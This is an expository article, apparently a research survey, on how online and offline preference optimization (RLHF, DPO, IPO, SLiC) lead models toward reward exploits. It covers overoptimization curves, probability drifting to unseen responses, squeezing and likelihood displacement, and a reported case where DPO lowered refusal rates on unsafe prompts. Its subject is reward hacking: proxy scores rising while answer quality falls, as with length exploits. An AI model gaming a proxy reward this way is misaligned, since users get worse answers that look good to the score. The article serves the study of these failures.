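# Online and Offline Preference Optimization: Which Reward Exploits Each Can Reach

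## Preference training, its three data regimes and what counts as an exploit

Preference optimization tunes a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. It comes after pretraining on a large body of text and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Developers like comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

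In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic method, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer method, drops the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Both methods raise a score that stands in for what the designers want. An exploit is a response that scores well but serves the user badly. How training reaches an exploit depends a good deal on whether it uses a fixed dataset (offline), rounds of new samples (iterative), or a continuous stream of the model's own responses (online).

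### From comparisons to an objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy. For a fixed prompt, π(y) is the probability of response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training.

Something has to connect pairwise choices to a numerical reward, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward r(y) and that a rater prefers A to B with probability

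σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

A rater is equally likely to choose either of two responses with equal rewards. The probability of choosing the higher-reward response is 62% if the rewards differ by 0.5 and 88% if they differ by 2. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Fitting a reward model means choosing the parameters that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

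RLHF then looks for the policy that maximizes

(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained policy's samples, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

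This objective has an exact solution. Define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substitute that for the reward in the objective and it collapses to β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term is a constant, and the second is zero when π equals π_opt and negative otherwise, so no policy does better than π_opt.

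What this means for any two responses is easiest to see as a ratio, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image-generating diffusion models, writes out:

π_opt(A) / π_opt(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

The optimum's odds between two responses are the starting odds multiplied by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. Since β is usually small, a large enough error in the reward can outweigh almost any starting odds against the worse response, and the optimum will then favor it.

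### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

DPO follows from the same formula in a few lines. Start from the expression for the reward just given, r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put it into the Bradley-Terry model for a winning response w and a losing response l. Both answer the same prompt, so the two β log Z terms cancel, which is lucky, because Z is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it in practice. What remains is the probability of the rater's choice in terms of the policy alone. Replace π_opt with the policy in training, take the negative logarithm, and the loss on one comparison is

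−log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] ).

The quantity β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the implicit reward. With β at 0.1, a response whose probability has doubled since training began has an implicit reward of about 0.07, and one whose probability has halved has an implicit reward of about −0.07. Each gradient step pushes the winner's log probability up and the loser's down, with more force on pairs where the loser has the higher implicit reward.

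In theory, then, DPO and RLHF aim at the same policy. This equivalence requires raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, a policy flexible enough to represent the optimum, and comparisons that together determine the reward of every response. Real datasets never satisfy the last condition. DPO also lacks a theoretical guarantee that expected reward rises when the loss falls, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

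### Who writes the responses, and who labels them

Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, acknowledge that the field has no unified definition of "online". They count RLHF as online because the reward model scores fresh responses during training. They also report the opposite view, that RLHF with a frozen reward model is offline because a reward model that never changes cannot stand in for a live environment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the word only for setups in which a new reward model is periodically trained on new human comparisons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, prefer to sort methods by where the training responses come from, which they treat as related to the online/offline distinction but separate from it.

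Preference training setups differ in where the responses come from and in who or what labels them, and these two questions are easy to confuse. The responses may be a fixed set collected earlier, or the policy may generate them as it changes during training. The labels may come from raters who finished their work before training started, from a frozen reward model, from one that developers keep updating, or from an environment that reacts to what the model does. The choice of algorithm is a separate question, since DPO's loss can be computed on any labelled pair, whatever its source.

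In its original form, DPO uses a dataset of past comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues would ideally draw those responses from the reference policy, but they expect practitioners to reuse public datasets written by other models. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this mismatch using responses from one of Google's PaLM 2 models. GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller model, assigned them much lower probability than its own responses. Having the model write its own dataset helps only at the start. *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes a system for training research agents, samples several trajectories per task from the fine-tuned model, has a stronger model score them, and pairs the two best with the two worst, for about 21,000 pairs in all. This is still offline training, because the dataset stays fixed while the policy changes from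 the first update onward.

Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, vary the number of training steps, s, between updates to the model that generates responses. When s is infinite, every response comes from the starting model, and the method is offline DPO. When s is 1, each batch comes from the current policy, and the method is online DPO. They also try 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. Iterative DPO in the usual sense is closer to offline, since it trains on a whole dataset between updates to the generating model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, is online by design, though it can make a few updates on slightly stale samples.

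Labels vary just as much. In standard RLHF the reward model is frozen, so the online method has no more human information than the offline one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the reward model learned from the same comparisons an offline method would train on. Online training has the reward model score new responses, and those scores are extrapolations from the old data. Guo and colleagues likewise observe that such a model usually scores responses from outside the distribution it learned on. They replace it with a large language model that judges each new pair, which removes the separate reward model but leaves the judge's own blind spots.

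Refreshing the labels is a different kind of change. In *AERO* (2026), a round-based version of DPO, the latest policy writes 20 candidate responses per prompt. An oracle, standing for the true source of preferences, labels the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and the ensemble labels the rest. The reward models are trained only on the oracle's labels, because otherwise the ensemble would learn from its own predictions. Where a program can check the answer, developers may skip learned rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for training on programmatic correctness checks with a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that compares each sampled response with the average of its group. Such checks are also proxies, though narrower than learned rewards.

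| Who writes the responses | Who labels them | Example | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, before training | Past raters | DPO in its original form | Offline |
| The starting policy, before training | An AI judge, once | *OffSeeker* | Offline |
| The latest policy, in rounds | A frozen reward model | Iterative DPO in its common form | Iterative |
| The latest policy, in rounds | An oracle and a refreshed ensemble | *AERO* | Iterative |
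| The current policy | A frozen reward model | PPO in standard RLHF; online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues | Online |
| The current policy | An AI judge | Online DPO in Guo and colleagues | Online |
| The current policy | A program or environment | GRPO in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Online |

### Overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and the true reward is what the designers want. An exploit is a response, or a course of action, with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to favor length without limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI saw policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

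Their 2022 paper is the origin of the curve that nearly all later work on the subject reproduces or argues with. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which they held back for testing. They trained proxy reward models on the rest, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters in size, and optimized policies against each proxy. They did this both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimization went on, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

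best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy reward model's size and its data. b shrinks as the reward model grows, so larger reward models withstand more optimization. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then held at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Overoptimization is the falling part of the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as a regime in which increasing proxy reward strictly decreases true reward. Random noise in the proxy is not enough to cause this. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimization would waste some effort selecting for noise, but the gold reward would keep rising. They attribute most of the decline to responses outside the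 distribution on which the proxy was trained, which is where length exploits occur. They also warn against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same result, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

How much optimization can a given dataset support? Aouad and colleagues answer this for a stylized world in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s.d. With M comparisons, of which a fraction p of responses is relevant to any one prompt, and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

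s.d. · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Raising the KL budget much beyond the logarithm of the number of comparisons therefore brings no further gain. Leaving p aside, doubling the gain that the data can support requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The functional form closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model of 70 billion parameters. But in the theory, the data give no reason to rate a response that nobody compared as better or worse than average. Real reward models generalize to responses they have never seen, and they give some bad ones high scores because they generalize badly.

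### One prompt, three responses

As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: an ordinary one, a better one and an exploit. The reference policy gives them probabilities of about 0.9, 0.1 and 0.000001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 0.5 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and −1, so the proxy is accurate for the first two responses but far too high for the exploit.

With β at 0.1, the closed-form optimum multiplies these starting probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(5) ≈ 148 and exp(20) ≈ 485 million. The resulting weights are 0.9, 14.8 and 485. After normalization the exploit has about 97% of the probability, the better response 3%, and the ordinary one 0.2%. The same calculation at other values of β gives:

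| β | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 23% | 0.005% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 57% | 1% | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 21% | 65% | 14% | 2.6 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 3% | 97% | 13.3 | 1.95 | −0.95 |

The proxy reward keeps rising down the table, while the true reward rises and then collapses, as in an overoptimization curve. Most of the collapse happens over a narrow range of β near 0.13, where the exploit becomes more likely than the better response.

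These are ideal optima, though. They depend only on the reference policy, the rewards and β, not on the number of samples, the contents of the dataset or the length of the run. The optimum in the last row is also very far from the reference policy. In best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching 13.3 nats would mean choosing among about 1.6 million responses to one prompt.

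### Reachability and the three routes

An exploit is reachable for a given training procedure if the procedure can raise it to a material probability with its finite data and steps. An exploit can therefore exist without being reachable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this distinction formally. It defines "capacity" as the largest overestimate by the proxy that any policy in a given class and budget attains, and states that capacity does not predict what a particular optimizer will find. Allowing policies to move further from the starting policy can loosen the bound on that overestimate even when training does not reach the policies that the proxy greatly overestimates.

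Whether a proxy reward can be hacked depends heavily on the set of policies available. Two rewards are unhackable on a set if no move from one policy in it to another raises one reward while lowering the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, on a set containing an open region, such as all possible mixtures of three responses, the only unhackable proxies are trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Under a mild condition, a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. In the toy case, the flawed proxy is safe if the policy can only mix the ordinary and the better response, but it can be exploited once training can move probability to the third.

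That can happen in three ways. First, the exploit may already be in the data because a past rater or judge saw it and preferred it. Training that fits the labels will then make the exploit more likely, without any search.

The exploit may instead gain probability by extrapolation. A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update on the ordinary and better responses also shifts the exploit's probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and its relatives overoptimize without a separate reward model, and trace this to a loss that leaves the probability of unseen responses largely undetermined. DPO does not use the reward model that would give the exploit a 2. Its proxy is the implicit reward, which by definition rises if the exploit's probability rises during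 training, even if nobody has scored the exploit.

In the remaining route, the policy writes the exploit and a live source of reward scores it highly. The update makes the exploit more probable, so later batches contain it more often and it is reinforced further. The routes can also combine. A reward model may extrapolate from fixed comparisons to a falsely high score for some response, which does no harm until a policy writes that response.

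Unlike the toy case, real responses are sequences of tokens. Zhao and colleagues separate whether the policy reaches the relevant opening words with non-negligible probability from whether it then takes the relevant next step, and reachability depends on both. An exploit with a probability of one in a million could require a single very unlikely token, or six successive choices that each had a one-in-ten chance. In the second case, an update that favors the opening for an unrelated reason also makes the full exploit more likely.

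A finite run at β = 0.1 may not bring the exploit's share near 97%. Offline, unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons between the ordinary and the better response would fix the odds between those two at about 16.5 to 1 but would not determine the exploit's share. Theorists study this gap through coverage, the probability that the data source gives to the responses another policy would produce. Online, the reward model would score the exploit at 2 as soon as the policy produced it, but a policy that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of producing it can train for a long time before doing so.

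## How DPO moves probability to responses it never saw

DPO's loss uses the policy's probabilities only for responses in the dataset. In the earlier three-response example, a policy that gives the exploit 99% of its probability has the same loss as one that gives it none, as long as both divide the rest between the better and the ordinary response at the fitted odds of 16.5 to 1.

### What the comparisons leave open

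Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on overoptimization, put this in terms of linear algebra. List every possible pair of a prompt and a response, and write the policy as a long vector v whose entry for each pair is log π(y) − log π_ref(y). Then turn comparison number i into a "query vector" q_i of the same length, with +1 at the winner, −1 at the loser and 0 everywhere else. The product q_i · v is the winner's entry minus the loser's, which is the margin between them. The loss over the dataset is

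sum over i of g(β · q_i · v).

With g(t) = −log σ(t), this is DPO. IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) change only g. IPO uses a squared error, which moves the margin toward a fixed target. SLiC uses a hinge, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough.

The query vectors form the rows of a matrix Q, which has one row per comparison and one column for every possible response to every possible prompt, so it has far more columns than rows. The null space of Q is the set of vectors u for which Qu = 0. Adding any such u to the policy's log probabilities leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A response that appears in no comparison has a column of zeros, so only the requirement that probabilities sum to one limits its entry in u.

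By Proposition 1 in the paper, the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on unseen responses if two conditions hold. Some nonzero vector in the null space must involve only responses in the data, and every prompt must have at least one response outside the data. The proof starts from any minimum and makes two changes that don't affect the loss. It first adds a null-space vector that lowers the probability of at least one response in the data, then adjusts the probability of an unseen response until the total is one again.

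The second condition holds for practically any dataset. Rafailov and colleagues call the first one harder to satisfy and give conflicting preferences as a case where it holds, but it doesn't require a conflict. Lowering the log probability of every listed response by the same amount always preserves the margins, and therefore DPO's loss. A conflict gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin. If raters always choose A over B, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum, but lowering the log probabilities equally still leaves the loss unchanged at any point along the way.

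Rafailov and colleagues' smallest case has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory comparisons: y1 beats y2, and y2 beats y1. The query vectors are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). If the reference policy gives y1 and y2 equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained policy also gives them equal probability, at 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) both reach this minimum. Rafailov and colleagues include (0, 0, 1) among the minima, though strictly it is the limit of policies of the form (p, p, 1 − 2p) as p approaches zero, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Because p can be arbitrarily small, nearly all the probability can go to y3, which no rater has compared with anything.

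The KL penalty in the RLHF objective would differ between these policies, because it averages over everything the policy produces. In DPO, β only multiplies the margins of the preference pairs in the dataset.

Training won't necessarily end at a bad minimum. It starts from the reference policy, and the network and optimizer determine which minimum it approaches. But Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the margin is zero at the reference policy whatever the raters preferred, and that for virtually any real set of preferences, the DPO and IPO losses fall as the margin moves away from zero. Training therefore changes the policy even on prompts where the reference policy was already optimal.

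### One preference pair in a small tree

To see where DPO moves probability, Rafailov and colleagues built a decision problem small enough to track the probability of every path. Starting from a single root, a policy chooses one of three actions at each step, as a language model chooses tokens. Two choices lead to one of nine leaves, and any action at a leaf ends the trajectory. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three demonstrations, one through each branch of the root. Then they trained it on a single comparison, in which the demonstration through the middle branch was preferred to one of the others.

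DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved much of the probability to trajectories outside the preference data, concentrating it on a few of them. The probability of the two compared trajectories could fall substantially during training. Similar trends appeared at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, but results varied even among three repetitions with the same β, and in one DPO run the preferred trajectory kept much of its probability. Such variation would be expected if many solutions fit the data equally well. The experiment shows that drift can happen without a large language model or a messy dataset. Because it deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data, it does not show how large the drift would be in practice.

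Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a token-level reason. One can read a DPO-trained network's next-token scores as estimates of future reward. The value of a half-written response depends on all the tokens that could follow, including ones that appear in no comparison. When β is small, this value is close to the highest estimate among the possible next tokens, so overestimating an unseen token can also inflate the value of the text before it.

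### Why the winner loses probability too

Running DPO on real language models often lowers the probability of both the winner and the loser. The loss allows this because the margin still grows when the winner's probability falls proportionally less than the loser's. The winner's drop is still surprising, because each gradient step includes a term that pushes its probability up.

Averaging partly explains why the winning responses lose probability. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the winners before DPO begins, so the winners resemble samples from it. Over such samples, the average of log(π/π_ref) is minus a KL divergence and can't be positive. If the policy moves away from the reference at all, the winners' average log probability has to fall. Rafailov and colleagues use this argument to explain why falling likelihoods need not be a fault. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024),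 in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that it is more natural to treat the reference policy as the source of both winners and losers. The averaging argument would then apply to the two groups together, so the winners' average wouldn't have to fall. In either case, we can't infer from the average where the probability goes.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found one destination, the outputs that were already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The leading token gets by far the biggest boost. Here is the calculation for four tokens and a step of size one:

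| Starting probability | After pushing down the 1% token | After pushing down the 70% token |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | 14% | 28% |
| 9% | 5.6% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down the 1% token lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but lowers the combined probability of the two middle tokens by more than nine. All of this probability goes to the most likely token. Pushing down the most likely token doesn't cause this loss. Offline losers are often unlikely, like the 1% token, because another model wrote them or because earlier training steps lowered their probability. Pushing up the winner has the opposite effect on the other tokens, and it cancels the squeeze wherever the winner and loser share the same preceding text. Once the two texts diverge, the cancellation is no longer exact.

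To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response, including rephrasings that were not in the training data. Almost all of these probabilities fell during DPO, and those of rephrased losing responses fell faster than those of rephrased winning ones. But the probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the winning response rose. The combined log probability of these tokens went from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a faster rise than that of the winning responses during supervised fine-tuning. Together, these tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why heavily trained models repeat phrases.

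Their remedy is also evidence for the mechanism. They fine-tuned a model on the losers as well as the winners before DPO, so that the losers would be more likely when DPO started pushing them down. Before DPO, this model did slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on the winners, as expected. After four epochs of DPO, it beat the winners-only model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% judged by Claude, and squeezing was weaker.

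Later papers examine more precisely how the downward push causes the problem. In models that handle images as well as text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) ties squeezing to losers that the model already rejects easily. DPO's loss on such pairs is small, but the push on the loser often stays too large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, and that a training method that favors flatter regions reduces squeezing. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that softening the push on the loser markedly reduces it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that negative gradients, which produce this downward push, also occur in GRPO and in methods for making a model forget material.

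### When the probability goes to an opposite answer

Squeezing moves probability toward responses the model already tended to write. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that probability can also move to responses that are nearly the opposite of the preferred one. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for any fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

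Earlier researchers had attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed the last two factors by training on one prompt with one-word answers. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and used DPO to train them to prefer one answer over another. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, and the probability moved to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B, a smaller model, was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

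This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. One DPO step on a pair of one-word responses moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. The better another token's vector lines up with that difference, the more its score rises.

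Suppose these vectors had a single coordinate, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Subtracting the loser, "Never", from the winner, "No", gives +0.5. Moving the hidden embedding in that direction raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the score of "No". Training also adjusts the winner's own vector, which helps raise its score but may not offset the drop. When two answers are nearly alike, the difference between them can have little to do with what makes either one good.

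Squeezing and likelihood displacement are different effects, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats them as the same. They overlap in long responses but can be separated in the one-word experiments, where the winner and loser share all their preceding text. The squeezing terms cancel in that case, so the result must come from the geometry of the token vectors.

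For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings along each text. They sum the embeddings for the winner and for the loser, then take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the winner's sum. They computed this score for every pair in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs that differed in score from group to group. Winners lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

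In the most worrying case, DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often, even though refusals were labelled as better than compliance. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, and another reward model broke the tie. DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Some pairs contained two harmful answers, but these do not fully explain the drop, because refusal rates also fell when the team trained only on pairs of refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop.

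The model being trained wrote these answers itself, so sampling the dataset from the starting policy does not prevent displacement. The two responses in each pair also need to differ in the behavior that training is meant to change.

### When the same drift helps

If the best response is missing from the data, a policy can reach it only by moving probability away from the responses in the data. Song and colleagues give a linear example in which DPO does this correctly. The responses y1, y2 and y3 have feature vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy's log odds and the true reward are both linear in the features, and the data contain only comparisons between y1 and y2.

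For y3 to be the best response, the reward must weight the second feature more heavily than the first, say 10 against 1. (Song and colleagues print these weights in the opposite order, which would make y1 best and contradict their conclusion.) The rewards for y1, y2 and y3 are then 1, 5.5 and 10. Raters prefer y2 to y1, and with enough comparisons DPO learns that the gap between their rewards is 4.5. Since y2 lies exactly halfway between y1 and y3, the gap between y2 and y3 is also 4.5, by linearity. At β = 1 the fitted policy gives y1 about 0.01%, y2 about 1.1% and y3 about 98.9%. Although raters preferred y2, its probability correctly falls from 33% to about 1%, because y3 has a much higher reward.

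Song and colleagues found the same behavior in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. The data contained 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and online training with a learned reward model made the preferred responses in the data less likely and the best response more likely. The researchers then ran DPO on 500 responses without shared features, so that learning about one response revealed nothing about any other. The average probability of unseen responses rose again, but DPO could no longer distinguish the good ones from the bad. They argue from this contrast that DPO depends on generalization to succeed. The result also fits their separate theorem that offline methods need broader coverage than online ones.

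Experiments on real models also give no reason to keep the winners' probability as high as possible. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that a higher probability for winners did not reliably bring better answers. A somewhat lower probability tended to make outputs more varied and to help on new prompts. They propose two signs that the probability has fallen too far. The first is a drop in the entropy, or evenness, of the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens while the winner is losing probability, which suggests that probability is concentrating on other tokens. The second is a drop in the total probability of those ten, which makes stray tokens more likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that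 the push against losers, which also causes squeezing, affects behavior outside the training distribution mainly late in training and may contribute to DPO's advantage there over supervised fine-tuning.

### Drift is not a search for reward

If y3 in the linear example had the same features but were an exploit with a true reward of −10, it would still end up with 98.9% of the probability. The comparisons between y1 and y2 would stay the same, so every gradient step would too. DPO never scores y3 during training, so the quality of y3 can't affect the result. Online training differs because a high score for a sampled response causes the next update to favor it.

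Probability can still drift to an exploit when the exploit has more of the feature that distinguished winners from losers. For example, the three responses could be a short, a medium and a very long answer. Raters may sensibly prefer the medium answer to the short one, but a policy that has learned a linear preference for length will favor the very long one even more, as would a reward model with the same bias.

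Squeezing amplifies a different kind of exploit, one that is already among the model's most likely continuations. Stock phrases and repetition are plausible candidates. Ren and Sutherland expect the harm to be worse if the model then trains on its own outputs over several rounds. Razin and colleagues found that when pairs are nearly identical, training on the small difference between two acceptable answers can move probability to an unacceptable one.

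Drift is much less likely to produce an exploit that requires an exact series of unusual steps. The exploit in the earlier example takes six choices, each with a one-in-ten chance. If drift doubled the probability of every choice, the probability of the whole exploit would rise from 0.0001% to about 0.006%. It would reach 1.6% only if drift raised all six probabilities to one half. The offline loss gives no reward for completing the sequence, so no update reinforces the six choices together.

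## Measured overoptimization in offline training

Moving probability to unseen responses is harmful only if the model's answers get worse. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues measured answer quality during offline training and found that it peaked and then declined. Researchers have since seen the same pattern in newer and larger models, but they disagree about whether to call it reward hacking.

### The Pythia experiments

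Rafailov and colleagues trained open Pythia models from 2023, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. The training data contained about 92,000 pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for a total of 63 configurations. Each run made one pass through the data. As a stand-in for true reward, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

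For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. With a weak penalty (a small β), most runs did best in the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150, so the decline began soon after the learning rate reached its full value.

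With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a dip between two neighboring checkpoints means little. The pattern is convincing because it recurs across losses, model sizes and values of β. Rafailov and colleagues also saw it with Gemma-2-2B, a newer model, on a dialogue dataset.

IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and SLiC did, and it overoptimized less. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference policy, and its win rates were the lowest and started to decline almost immediately. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. A penalty on length changed the curves but did not remove the overoptimization, so length bias does not fully explain it.

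To describe the curves, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, with win rate in place of gold reward:

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d), where d = √KL.

This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If R is the gain over the starting policy, as it was for Gao and colleagues, R falls back to zero when d is e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

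The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling has this second form, so the offline data fit both of their formulas about equally well. The fit supports √KL as a useful measure of distance, but it is weak evidence that performance declines for the same reason in DPO and reinforcement learning.

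### Why the loss doesn't show when to stop

In ordinary supervised training, developers hold back some data and stop when the loss on it no longer improves. Rafailov and colleagues' results suggest that this would not work well for offline preference optimization. They compared each checkpoint's win rate with its loss and with its implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the winner has the higher implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, neither measure was closely related to win rate. For IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relation to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation disappeared among checkpoints of the same model size.

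One reason is that DPO's loss measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on each pair, which can differ a lot from what the policy is likely to write. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how far the loss must fall to correct a pair that the reference policy ranks wrongly. If the reference policy gives the loser a log probability that is higher than the winner's by c, training makes the winner the likelier response only when the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1 and c at 10, the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to below 0.31. With c at 50, it has to fall below 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly were in the right order by the time the validation loss reached its minimum.

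A policy with a worse DPO loss can have a higher win rate, even when the loss is computed on online samples. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an example with two policies. The one with a loss of 0.51 beats the original model 54% of the time, while the one with a loss of 0.78 beats it 67% of the time.

A developer who wants to stop at the peak therefore needs to sample answers at several checkpoints and have a person or a model judge them. The extra evaluation removes some of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

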